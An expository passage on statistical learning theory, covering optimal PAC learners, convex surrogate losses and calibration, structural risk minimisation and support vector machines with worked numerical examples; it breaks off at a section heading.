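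Building on work by Hans Simon, Steve Hanneke found a learner in 2016 whose bound has no logarithm. It takes a majority vote over rules trained on many overlapping parts of the sample. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) recounts that the algorithm and its analysis were quite involved, and that others looked for something simpler. In 2023 Kasper Green Larsen proved that bagging, an old and widely used method that trains rules on random resamples of the data and lets them vote, is also optimal. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) deals with the computing time of optimal learners. It uses the fact that ERM on a number of cases proportional to d already has a small constant error with probability at least 1 − e^(−d), so voting methods can use it as a component that takes little computing time.

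The simplest candidate for an optimal method splits the sample into three equal blocks, trains a rule on each block, and answers with the majority vote. Any rule that makes no training errors can be used. Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that this method is optimal. They proved it for the average error, and up to a factor of ln ln for the bound that holds with probability 1 − δ. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the full conjecture in June 2026.

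The proof uses the fact that the majority is wrong on an input only if at least two of the three rules are wrong there. The error of the vote is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities that each pair of rules is wrong together. A single rule's error may include the extra logarithm, but the blocks are independent, so the rules tend to err on different inputs. In the example with d = 1, the three rules usually put their mistaken 1 on different inputs, and the vote removes it. The main step of the proof shows that the probability that two such rules are both wrong is of order d/n for any class of VC dimension d, with a matching bound on how often it is much larger. Earlier proofs compared rules trained on nested samples, and the nesting produced the ln ln factor.

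The theorem establishes how the error of the vote depends on d, δ and n, but its bound is too loose to be useful for samples of ordinary size. Its constant is 10⁷, so for d = 3 and δ = 0.05 the bound drops below one half only when n exceeds about 120 million. By comparison, Vapnik's 1998 bound for a line without training errors is 0.11 with 1,000 cases.

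## Minimising the probability of error through other losses

Theorems about ERM assume that the learner can find the function with the smallest empirical risk, which is difficult with 0-1 loss. Suppose a learner classifies 1,000 cases with a line. A tiny change in the line's weights usually moves no case across it, so the number of errors stays the same. The empirical risk is therefore flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. As Vapnik noted in 1999, its gradient is either zero or undefined. Gradient descent therefore cannot use it to find changes in the weights that lower the loss.

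Neural networks avoid this problem by replacing the step from one label to the other with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, while estimating the weights. The trained network uses the step again to classify new cases. A steep sigmoid is close to the step but slows gradient descent, and Vapnik counted the choice of steepness among the three main problems of the method.

### How hard the search is

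Other search methods do not need a gradient, but for linear rules probably none of them can be both fast and reliable on noisy data. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) gave strong evidence for this in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*. A monomial is a rule that answers 1 only when certain yes-or-no features have given values, such as "the message contains the word *prize* and not the word *meeting*". Every monomial is also a linear rule. The paper proves that, for every constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a linear rule that labels a fraction 1/2 + ε of the given examples correctly, even when some monomial labels a fraction 1 − ε of them correctly. NP-hard means that a fast algorithm for this task would give fast algorithms for thousands of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

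For ε = 0.01, finding a linear rule that is right on 51 per cent of the examples is NP-hard even when a rule that is right on 99 per cent exists. Always giving the more common label is right on at least 50 per cent, so the theorem leaves almost no room for improvement. Earlier proofs had shown much less, for instance that it is hard to guarantee more than 261/262 of the best possible score.

The theorem concerns the worst case, where the wrong labels may fall anywhere. If some line fits all the cases, linear programming finds one quickly. Efficient algorithms also exist when each label flips at random with a fixed probability. The theorem covers only learners that output linear rules. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) extends the hardness result to learners that may output polynomial rules of any constant degree. For learners that may output any rule,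 *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) reports that no NP-hardness result is known, but it proves that if a certain problem about random parity equations is hard, no efficient learner can stay within a constant factor of the best linear rule's error.

### Convex replacements

Most practical methods replace the 0-1 loss with one that is easier to minimise. Let the label y be −1 or +1, and let f(x) be a real number, with the answer +1 if f(x) > 0 and −1 otherwise. The product m = y f(x), called the margin, is positive when the answer is right, and large when f(x) is also far from zero. The replacement loss φ(m) is a function of the margin.

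The common choices are convex, meaning that their graphs never curve downwards. If f is linear in its weights, the average loss is also convex in the weights, so any local minimum is a global one. The table lists four of these losses. The third column gives the f(x) that minimises the average loss at an input where the label +1 has probability p, and the last column gives the guarantee explained below.

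| Loss | φ(m) | Best f(x) | Excess error if the excess loss is ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | +1 if p > 1/2, −1 if p < 1/2 | at most ε |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 2p − 1 | at most √ε |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + e^(−m)) | ln(p/(1 − p)) | at most √(2ε) |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) | at most √(2ε) |

Support vector machines use the hinge loss, logistic regression and most neural network classifiers use the logistic loss, and the boosting algorithm AdaBoost uses the exponential loss. The squared loss here is the ordinary (y − f(x))², because y² = 1. It penalises even answers that are right by a wide margin. At m = 3 it is 4, the same as at m = −1.

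### Calibration

Suppose that at some input the label +1 has probability 0.7. Answering −1 instead of +1 raises the probability of error from 0.3 to 0.7, an increase of 0.4. With the hinge loss, the best value is f(x) = 1, where the expected loss is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The best value that gives the wrong answer is f(x) = 0, where the expected loss is 1, so the difference is again 0.4. With the exponential loss, the best value is f(x) = 0.42, where the expected loss is 0.917, and the best wrong answer again has an expected loss of 1. The difference is only 0.083, but it is positive, so minimising the loss still gives the right sign.

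Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, call a loss classification-calibrated if this difference is positive for every p other than 1/2. A convex loss is calibrated exactly when it has a slope at m = 0 and the slope is negative. Write R_φ(f) for the average replacement loss of f, R_φ* for the smallest value that any function can reach, and f* for the Bayes rule. Their theorem is that for every function f and every distribution

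ψ(R(f) − R(f*)) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ*.

For convex losses, ψ(θ) is the extra expected loss from predicting the wrong sign when p = (1 + θ)/2. It equals θ for the hinge loss, θ² for the squared loss and 1 − √(1 − θ²) for the exponential loss. Solving for the excess error gives the last column of the table. Tong Zhang derived several inequalities of this kind in 2004. Bartlett and colleagues generalised them and showed that no larger ψ would be valid for every distribution.

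An excess hinge loss of 0.01 therefore limits the excess error to 0.01, while the same excess in squared loss limits it only to 0.1. The square root comes from inputs where p is close to 1/2. If p is at least β away from 1/2 at every input, the excess error is at most the excess squared loss divided by 2β. With β = 0.2, the limit of 0.1 falls to 0.025.

Replacement losses can also help with estimation. Bartlett and colleagues point out that minimising a suitable replacement loss permits upper bounds on the risk even for some classes of infinite VC dimension, for which ERM with 0-1 loss has no such bound.

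### Inside a restricted class

The calibration theorem compares f with the best of all functions. If the aim is instead to match f_F, the best function in F, minimising a calibrated loss can fail badly.

Let F contain the functions f(x) = wx, with one adjustable weight w. Suppose that 90 per cent of cases have x = 1 and label +1, and 10 per cent have x = 20 and label −1. Any positive w answers +1 everywhere and errs on 10 per cent of cases. Any negative w errs on 90 per cent. The average hinge loss is

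0.9 max(0, 1 − w) + 0.1 max(0, 1 + 20w).

Between w = −0.05 and w = 1 this equals 1 + 1.1w, so it falls as w decreases. Below −0.05 the second term is zero and the first keeps growing as w decreases. The minimum is therefore at w = −0.05, where the loss is 0.945 and the function is wrong on 90 per cent of cases. More data would not help, because this is the minimum for the true distribution.

The 0-1 loss counts each mistake once, but the hinge loss of a mistake grows with the size of f(x), which is twenty times larger at x = 20 than at x = 1. The other convex losses behave the same way. At w = 0, the slope of the average loss is 0.9φ′(0) − 0.1 × 20φ′(0) = −1.1φ′(0), which is positive for every calibrated convex loss because φ′(0) is negative. The minimum therefore lies at a negative w. The calibration theorem still holds, but it only guarantees an error of at most 0.945. A richer class of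 functions removes the problem. With an added constant, f(x) = wx + b can equal +1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = 20, which makes the hinge loss zero.

The hardness theorem implies that failures of this kind are unavoidable. A computer can quickly minimise a convex loss over linear functions, so if the result were always close to the best linear rule, this method would solve an NP-hard problem quickly.

Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021), in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, asked which losses still work when rules are restricted for reasons outside the data, such as fairness or ease of explanation. They separate restrictions on a rule's answers from restrictions on the formula for f. If only the answers are restricted, minimising the hinge loss still leads to the best permitted rule, and the hinge loss is the only loss, up to a constant factor, for which this is true in general.

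The reason is that the two differences of 0.4 above match. For example, suppose the inputs x = 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the label 1 has probability 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 at these inputs, respectively. Only threshold rules are allowed, but f may take any real values whose signs give such a rule (0 stands for the label −1). The table shows the smallest average loss for each rule.

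| Answers at x = 1, 2, 3 | Risk | Hinge loss | Exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The hinge loss is always the risk plus 0.13, so both rank the rules in the same order. The exponential loss is smallest for the rule that always answers 0, but that rule is not the best.

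But this set of functions is not convex, so the hinge loss brings no clear computational advantage. Kitagawa and colleagues show that for monotone rules, including threshold rules, it is enough to search the non-decreasing functions with values between −1 and 1. That set is convex, and linear programming finds the minimum. Restricting the search further, to linear non-decreasing functions, can make even the hinge loss fail. The functions wx fail for the same reason, because the formula forces f(20) to be twenty times f(1).

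### Consistency relative to a class

A newer line of work puts the class into the guarantee. A replacement loss is consistent relative to F if, whenever the replacement loss of a sequence of functions in F approaches the smallest value in F, their risk also approaches R(f_F). The literature calls this H-consistency, because many authors write H for the class. By this definition, the hinge loss is not consistent relative to the functions wx. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, develops bounds that also apply to functions that only nearly minimise the loss. They have the form

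R(f) − R(f_F) + M ≤ Γ(R_φ(f) − R_φ(F) + M_φ),

where R_φ(F) is the smallest replacement loss in the class and Γ is an increasing function, such as Γ(t) = t for the hinge loss when the functions in F can take any value at each input.

M and M_φ are the minimizability gaps for the 0-1 loss and the replacement loss. Each is the difference between the smallest average loss of a single function in F and the average loss from picking the best function in F separately for each input. In the example, w = 1 has no hinge loss at x = 1 and w = −0.05 has none at x = 20, so M_φ equals the smallest average hinge loss in F, 0.945. M is 0.1. The bound then reduces to R(f) ≤ R_φ(f), which for w = −0.05 means 0.9 ≤ 0.945. This is true but does not show that a rule with an error of 0.1 exists.

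The bounds are informative when the gaps are small. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) notes that the gaps vanish when some function in the class fits the problem perfectly. Otherwise they depend on the unknown distribution, and Zhong concedes that they cannot be estimated.

The bounds show how the class affects the comparison of losses. For linear functions w·x + b on inputs of length at most 1, with |b| ≤ B, the hinge bound becomes weaker by a factor of 1/B when B is below 1. This is because the function equals b at x = 0, so it cannot reach ±1, where the hinge loss is smallest. Zhong also proves that no useful bound exists for some target losses. For example, the usual convex replacements have no nontrivial bound for the adversarial loss, which counts a case as wrong if a small change to the input can make the answer wrong.

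*A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) studies how quickly these bounds shrink. For smooth losses the rate is the square root, as in the table of losses, because these losses are curved at zero. When p = (1 + t)/2 and t is small, moving f(x) away from zero lowers the expected loss by an amount proportional to t·f(x) but raises it by an amount proportional to f(x)², so the best net reduction is of order t². The hinge loss is straight between −1 and 1, so its best reduction is t. But the hinge loss has a corner at m = 1, and methods that follow its slope need more steps. Their error after T steps is of order 1/√T, compared with 1/T for smooth losses.

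Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, combine the two advantages with losses that are straight between −1 and 1 and continue as smooth curves outside, with matching slopes at the joins. They prove a linear bound, with Γ(t) = t, for classes whose functions can take any value at each input. In their experiments, the new loss beat the standard logistic-type loss by 2.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 images with corrupted labels. It also ran 23 times faster than a support vector method for sequences when labelling the words of a text. It does not solve the problem of restricted classes, because it is convex with slope −1 at zero, so in the example its minimum is also at a negative w.

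### Estimating the probability of each label

As the third column of the table of losses shows, minimising the hinge loss over all functions gives only the more probable label at each input, whereas the other losses give a value from which one can calculate p(x) = P(y = 1|x), the probability of the label +1. With these other losses, one can first compute an estimate q(x) of p(x), then answer +1 wherever q(x) is above one half. In his 2020 slides, Vapnik calls the squared-loss version of this method the standard replacement for minimising the probability of misclassification.

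If the estimate is good, so is the rule. A wrong answer at x raises the probability of error there by |2p(x) − 1|, or twice the distance from p(x) to one half. The threshold gives a wrong answer only if q(x) and p(x) lie on opposite sides of one half, and then that distance is at most |q(x) − p(x)|. Averaging over the inputs gives

R(f) − R(f*) ≤ 2 E|q(x) − p(x)| ≤ 2 √E[(q(x) − p(x))²],

where f is the threshold rule.

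Accurate estimates of p are sufficient for a good rule but not necessary. In the worked example at the start, p was 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3 at the three inputs. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.55, the average error is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the bound on the excess risk is 0.10, and the true excess is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If the estimates are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.45, the average error is much larger, 0.19, but the excess risk is zero because every estimate is on the correct side of one half.

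The inequality does not guarantee a low probability of error when the class of functions is restricted, either. Minimising the squared loss over the functions wx gives w ≈ −0.027, and the resulting rule is wrong on 90 per cent of cases. The inequality still holds, but its bound is 0.97 because the estimated probabilities are far from the true ones.

### Solving the specific problem directly

In his books of the 1990s, Vapnik argues against the two-stage route on the principle that someone with limited information should solve the problem at hand directly and never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step. His distinction between identification and imitation applies here because estimating p(x) is a more general task than classifying, and estimating the distribution of all the data is more general still. In 1999 he went further, arguing that if one needs labels only for a particular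 set of new cases, even choosing a function for all possible inputs is an intermediate problem, and one could infer those labels directly from the training cases.

By the threshold inequality, if n cases are enough to estimate p(x) with an average error of ε/2, they are enough to come within ε of the Bayes risk. Classification can also need far less data than estimation. For example, if p(x) varies irregularly between 0.6 and 0.9, the Bayes rule always predicts +1, and a learner choosing between the two constant rules finds it in at least 97 per cent of samples of 100 cases. Estimating p(x) would take cases near every input.

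The argument covers data but not computation, and the specific problem can be computationally harder. Fitting a linear function by least squares only requires solving a system of linear equations, while finding the linear rule with the fewest errors is NP-hard. In practice, a learner who avoids estimating probabilities usually minimises the hinge loss, which is also a substitute for the original problem and can also fail when the class of functions is restricted.

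Users may need estimated probabilities rather than just a classification rule. If losing an honest message is nine times as bad as letting spam through, a filter should reject a message only when the probability of spam is above 0.9. A filter that estimates this probability only needs its threshold moved. A rule trained with the hinge loss to treat both errors as equally bad does not give such probabilities, and it generally has to be trained again if one error becomes worse than the other.

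According to Lê (2025), in *Supervised Learning with Probabilistic Morphisms and Kernel Mean Embeddings*, Vapnik described both approaches in his 1998 book, choosing a function by its risk and estimating the stochastic dependency between x and y, and noted that the second would also solve classification. In his later theory he takes the second approach, estimating P(y = 1|x) and setting the threshold at one half.

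## Structural risk minimisation and support vector machines

The bounds on ERM assume a fixed function class, and their usefulness depends largely on which class is chosen. Structural risk minimisation (SRM), which Vapnik and Chervonenkis set out in their 1974 book, uses the data to choose among several classes and still gives a bound on the risk. Vapnik intended it for small samples, meaning fewer than about 20 cases per unit of VC dimension. With larger samples, the gap between training error and true error is small, and ERM is enough.

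### The procedure

1. Before seeing the data, fix a sequence of classes F₁ ⊂ F₂ ⊂ …, each contained in the next, with finite VC dimensions d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ …, and divide the allowed failure probability δ among them.
2. Run ERM in each class.
3. Add to each training error the penalty that the VC bound gives for that class.
4. Return the function with the smallest sum.

Suppose inputs have two coordinates and Fⱼ contains the rules that output 1 wherever a polynomial of degree at most j is positive. The VC dimension of Fⱼ equals the number of coefficients in a general polynomial of degree j. We set δ to 0.05, with 0.01 for each of five degrees, and use the penalty from Vapnik's 1998 bound. The training errors in the table are invented and, for simplicity, are the same at every sample size.

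| Degree | VC dimension | Training error | Sum, n = 1,000 | Sum, n = 10,000 | Sum, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.200 | 0.418 | 0.261 | 0.219 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.110 | **0.375** | 0.175 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.080 | 0.421 | **0.156** | 0.102 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.075 | 0.517 | 0.168 | **0.101** |
| 5 | 21 | 0.072 | 0.626 | 0.184 | 0.102 |

SRM selects the quadratic rule with 1,000 cases, the cubic with 10,000 and the quartic with 100,000. ERM over the largest class would select the rule of degree 5 every time, because its training error is the lowest. At n = 1,000, that rule's training error is 0.038 lower than the quadratic's, but its penalty is 0.29 higher.

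The learner divides δ because all five bounds must hold at once. For an infinite sequence of classes, it can give class j the share δ/2ʲ, which adds j ln 2 to the quantity D in Vapnik's bound. A larger share favours that class, much as a prior would. The learner can still end the search once the penalty alone exceeds the lowest sum of training error and penalty so far. In the simpler bound that Burges (1998) uses in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, with 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the penalty passes 1 when the VC dimension reaches about 3,700.

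The class with the smallest upper bound on the risk need not contain the function with the smallest risk. Burges treats the bound only as a guide, and points out that the nearest-neighbour rule often performs well even though its VC dimension is infinite.

### What SRM guarantees

Vapnik calls a structure on F admissible if it meets three conditions:

- the classes together are dense in F, so that some function in the sequence comes as close as one likes to any given function in F;
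- each class has a finite VC dimension;
- the losses of the functions in each class have an upper limit, which may grow from class to class.

With 0-1 loss the last condition always holds. By Vapnik's consistency theorem, if the structure is admissible, the risk of the function that SRM returns converges with probability one to the smallest risk in F, for any distribution and even if F has infinite VC dimension. For example, if the inputs lie in a bounded region, polynomials can approximate every rule, so the risk of SRM over polynomial classifiers approaches the Bayes risk. ERM over all polynomials has no such guarantee, because polynomials can fit any labels on distinct inputs.

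A companion theorem gives the rate. If the class index j grows with n slowly enough that dⱼ ln n / n goes to zero, the excess risk is of order

rⱼ + √(dⱼ ln n / n),

where rⱼ is the approximation error of class j. Suppose that rⱼ = 1/j for polynomials in two coordinates, whose VC dimension grows like j²/2. The two terms balance when the excess risk is of order (ln n / n)^(1/4), which is slow. Other distributions may have a much larger rⱼ, so the theorem gives no rate that holds for all of them.

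Consistency is also a weak reason to choose a learner. In the 2026 continuation of *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Tom Sterkenburg notes that a learner that merely memorises its cases is consistent when the possible inputs form a countable list, since its cases eventually include all the common ones. SRM has a stronger property, nonuniform learnability: the number of cases it needs to come within ε of a given function g in F depends on g but not on the distribution. A class is learnable in this sense exactly when it is a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension. The class of all polynomial classifiers is such a union, but the set of all rules on an infinite set of inputs is not, so no learner has this guarantee for every rule.

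The most informative result for a given sample is the oracle bound. Let cⱼ be a number such that, with probability at least 1 − δⱼ, risk and empirical risk differ by at most cⱼ for every function in Fⱼ, where δⱼ is that class's share of δ. Suppose that SRM uses cⱼ as its penalty and returns f_n from class s. Then for every class j and every g in Fⱼ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f_n) ≤ R_emp(f_n) + c_s ≤ R_emp(g) + cⱼ ≤ R(g) + 2cⱼ.

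The first and last steps use uniform convergence, and the middle one holds because SRM minimises the sum. If we knew the best class in advance, we could run ERM on it and get the same bound, except that we could use all of δ for that class. In the polynomial example, not knowing the class adds ln 5 ≈ 1.6 to D, and D is 92 for the cubic at n = 10,000.

Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, prove a version for the average over samples, in which the penalty counts only once:

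E R(f_n) − R(f*) ≤ minⱼ [ √((dⱼ ln 2n + ln 4)/n) + √(2 ln j / n) + rⱼ ] + 1/√n.

For the cubic class with 10,000 cases, the terms other than rⱼ are 0.100, 0.015 and 0.010. The 0.015 comes from not knowing which class is right.

The guarantee depends on how one cuts F into classes. Compare ERM over all quadratic rules, d = 6, with SRM over lines and quadratics with equal shares of δ. In the penalty, SRM replaces 6 by 3 + ln 2 = 3.7 if it looks among the lines and by 6.7 if it looks among the quadratics. It does better if a line is the best rule and slightly worse if not, and the theory cannot tell which holds. (Whether this vindicates Occam's razor is a separate question.)

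Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi also show that any good estimate of the risk can replace the VC bound in the penalty. One of their penalties is the largest difference, over functions in the class, between the error on the first half of the sample and the error on the second half. A learner can compute it by flipping the labels in one half and running ERM. In *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, Koltchinskii proposes a penalty based on random signs and shows that the usual VC penalties are conservative upper bounds on it.

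### Cross-validation, AIC and BIC

Most practitioners choose between classes by testing. In the simplest form, they set aside m cases, train one function per class on the rest, and keep the function with the fewest errors on the cases set aside. Those functions do not depend on the test cases, so the bound for a finite class applies. With five functions, m = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the risk of each exceeds its test error by at most 0.034, compared with an SRM penalty of 0.076 for the cubic at n = 10,000. However, setting aside 2,000 of the 10,000 cases leaves only 8,000 for training. Cross-validation reduces this loss by dividing the sample into, for example, ten blocks and testing on each block in turn after training on the other nine. Its theory is less complete because the ten training sets overlap, and Sterkenburg knows of no bounds for it like those for SRM. He still thinks that validation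 may be preferable when data are plentiful.

Statisticians also use criteria that look more like SRM. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) start from the log loss, the average of −ln of the probability that the fitted model gave to each observation. For a model with p parameters, AIC adds p/n and BIC adds p ln n / (2n). With ten parameters and 10,000 cases, these penalties are 0.001 and 0.0046. They are not directly comparable with 0.076, which is on the 0-1 scale, but they are far milder because AIC and BIC estimate typical behaviour in large samples, while SRM's penalty is set for the worst distribution at the given n.

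AIC is designed to select a model that predicts well, and BIC to select the most probable model. If the true model is among the candidates, the probability that BIC selects it approaches one as the sample grows. Both criteria need models that assign probabilities to data, and both penalise models by their number of parameters. They would therefore penalise the family sin(tx), which has one parameter, as much as a fitted constant. Structural risk minimisation excludes the family from any admissible structure because its VC dimension is infinite.

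### Margins as a structure

Functions can be ordered by properties other than polynomial degree. In *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues ordered linear classifiers by the length of the weight vector w, allowing ‖w‖² to be at most c₁, c₂ and so on. Weight decay, which minimises the training loss plus a multiple of ‖w‖², searches such a structure. They remark that the theory offers few guidelines for finding a good structure, and that the choice depends on what the designer knows about the problem.

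A hyperplane is the set of points where f(x) = w·x + b is zero, and dividing f(x) by the length of w gives the signed distance from x to the hyperplane. If each case has a label y of −1 or +1, then y f(x)/‖w‖ is its distance from the hyperplane, counted as negative when the case lies on the wrong side. Let ρ be the smallest of these distances in a sample that the hyperplane separates without error, so that an empty strip of width 2ρ lies between the two classes. Some authors use "margin" for ρ and others for 2ρ. Here it means ρ.

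Suppose that all inputs have k coordinates and lie in a ball of radius r. Vapnik's theorem, in the form that Burges corrected, states that separating hyperplanes with margin at least ρ have VC dimension

d ≤ min(⌈r²/ρ²⌉, k) + 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With r = 1 and ρ = 0.1 the limit is 101, even if k is a billion. In the plane, one can see why a wide strip shatters fewer points. An equilateral triangle in a circle of radius 1 has height 1.5, so a strip of width up to 1.5 fits between any corner and the other two. A wider strip cannot shatter any three points in the circle.

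Burges knew of no rigorous proof for one step of the usual derivation, which assumes that the best arrangement of points is the most symmetric one. For hyperplanes through the centre of the ball, a short argument avoids that step. Suppose that they shatter q points with margin ρ. For each labelling, some vector w of length 1 then satisfies yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ ρ for all i. Adding up the q inequalities gives

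qρ ≤ w·(Σ yᵢxᵢ) ≤ ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖.

Suppose we choose each label by tossing a fair coin. The average of ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖² is Σ‖xᵢ‖², since the cross terms average to zero, and this is at most qr². So for some labelling the length of Σ yᵢxᵢ is at most r√q. Then qρ ≤ r√q, so q ≤ r²/ρ².

The margin has to be fairly large to be informative. If the n inputs are perpendicular vectors of length r, which is possible when k ≥ n, a hyperplane can separate any labelling of them with margin r/√n. A learner therefore learns nothing from finding a margin of this size, and the theorem limits the VC dimension only to n + 1, which is too large for a useful bound on the risk.

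### The quadratic program

A support vector machine chooses the hyperplane with the largest margin. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not move the hyperplane, so one can fix the scale by requiring f(x) = ±1 at the nearest cases. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, and the task becomes

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training case.

Training a support vector machine means solving a convex quadratic program with linear constraints, so every local minimum is global. Vapnik contrasts support vector machines with neural networks, where the designer fixes the capacity by choosing an architecture and training then lowers the empirical risk. On separable data, a support vector machine instead holds the empirical risk at zero and minimises the capacity.

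To solve the program, attach a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint and form

L = ½‖w‖² − Σ αᵢ [yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − 1].

At the solution the derivatives of L with respect to w and b are zero, which gives w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Putting these back into L eliminates w and b and leaves the dual problem:

maximise Σ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ yᵢyⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ), subject to αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

The dual has one unknown per training case, however many coordinates the inputs have. At the solution, αᵢ can be positive only if yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1, which means the case lies on the edge of the strip. Cases with positive αᵢ are the support vectors. Vapnik called them extreme vectors in his 1979 book. Deleting all the other cases and training again would give the same hyperplane.

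Take four cases in the plane: (0, 0) with label −1, and (2, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 3) with label +1. The point (3, 3) lies far behind the others, so guess that its multiplier is zero. By symmetry (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same multiplier a, and the condition Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0 gives (0, 0) the multiplier 2a. Then w = (2a, 2a), and the dual objective is

4a − ½(4a² + 4a²) = 4a − 4a²,

which is largest at a = ½. So w = (1, 1). Since f(2, 0) = 2 + b must equal 1, b = −1. The rule answers +1 where x₁ + x₂ > 1, and its margin is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. At (3, 3) the function equals 5, which satisfies the constraint, so the guess was right. Burges offers a mechanical picture, in which each support vector presses on the boundary with force αᵢ. Here (0, 0) presses with force 1 from one side and the other two with ½ each from the other side, and the forces balance.

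### Soft margins

If no hyperplane separates the data, the constraints contradict each other. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the method to this case. They allow each case to violate its constraint by an amount ξᵢ ≥ 0, at a price:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ.

The smallest possible ξᵢ is max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)), the hinge loss. A misclassified case has ξᵢ of at least 1, so Σ ξᵢ is at least the number of training errors. The only change to the dual is that no αᵢ may exceed C.

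In the four-point example, (0, 0) has the multiplier 1, so any C of at least 1 leaves the solution unchanged. With C = ½, that multiplier drops to ½ and the other two to ¼. Then w = (½, ½), b = 0, and the margin doubles to 1.41. The boundary now runs through (0, 0), where ξ = 1. A small C gives a wide margin but allows violations, and C has the role that the choice of class has in SRM. Most users set C by cross-validation.

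### Kernels

The training inputs enter the dual only through the products xᵢ·xⱼ, and the finished rule needs only products with the support vectors:

f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ (xᵢ·x) + b.

One can map each input x to a vector Φ(x) with many more coordinates and look for a hyperplane in that larger space. Training uses these vectors only through their scalar products K(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′), so if a formula gives K, called a kernel, directly, there is no need to compute Φ. Mark Aizerman and colleagues had used the idea in 1964, and Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vapnik applied it to the largest-margin hyperplane in 1992. Vapnik's example is a polynomial of degree 4 or 5 on inputs with 200 coordinates, which would need a hyperplane in about a billion dimensions. Computing the kernel (x·x′ + 1)⁵ takes one scalar product and one power.

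The corners of a square make a second example that one can solve by hand. Let (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have label +1, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have label −1. No line separates them. Use the kernel K(x, x′) = (x·x′)², which corresponds to the map Φ(x) = (x₁², √2 x₁x₂, x₂²). K equals 4 for two corners with the same label and 0 for corners with different labels. By symmetry all four multipliers equal a single number a. The double sum in the dual has eight nonzero terms of 4a² each, so the objective is 4a − 16a², with its maximum at a = 1/8. The rule is

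f(x) = (1/8)[2(x₁ + x₂)² − 2(x₁ − x₂)²] = x₁x₂,

with b = 0. It answers +1 where the coordinates have the same sign, and it equals ±1 at all four corners, so all four are support vectors.

Not every function of two inputs is a kernel. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, show that a symmetric K is a scalar product in some space exactly when it is positive definite, meaning that for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers c₁, …, cₙ

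Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0.

In one direction this is immediate, because the sum equals ‖Σ cᵢΦ(xᵢ)‖². For the other direction they construct a space out of functions. Let Φ(x) be the function K(·, x), which gives the similarity of every possible input to x. Form all finite sums f = Σ αᵢ K(·, xᵢ), and define the product of f with g = Σ βⱼ K(·, zⱼ) as

⟨f, g⟩ = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢβⱼ K(xᵢ, zⱼ).

It follows that ⟨f, K(·, x)⟩ = f(x), so the product with K(·, x) reproduces the value of f at x. Adding the limits of such functions completes the space, which is then called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Each positive definite kernel has exactly one such space. The inputs may be strings or graphs as well as vectors, since the definition requires of them only that K has a value for each pair.

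In this space the vector w is itself a function, Σ αᵢyᵢK(·, xᵢ), and its length measures how sharply it can vary. For any two inputs,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ √(K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′)).

With the Gaussian kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), f changes by at most 0.1‖f‖ between two inputs that are 0.1σ apart. Maximising the margin therefore means choosing the least variable function that fits the labels. The structure for SRM is the set of balls ‖f‖ ≤ c for increasing c.

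Without a limit on ‖f‖ the capacity is enormous. Burges computes that hyperplanes under the kernel (x·x′)⁴ have a VC dimension of 183,181,377 for images of 16 × 16 pixels. For the Gaussian kernel the VC dimension is infinite if inputs can lie anywhere. When all training inputs are many multiples of σ apart, K is nearly zero between different inputs, so their images in feature space are nearly perpendicular and a hyperplane can give them any labels. The Gaussian kernel's functions can also approximate every continuous function on a closed and bounded region. Ingo Steinwart used this property to prove that support vector machines with such kernels are universally consistent.

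### The margin comes after the data

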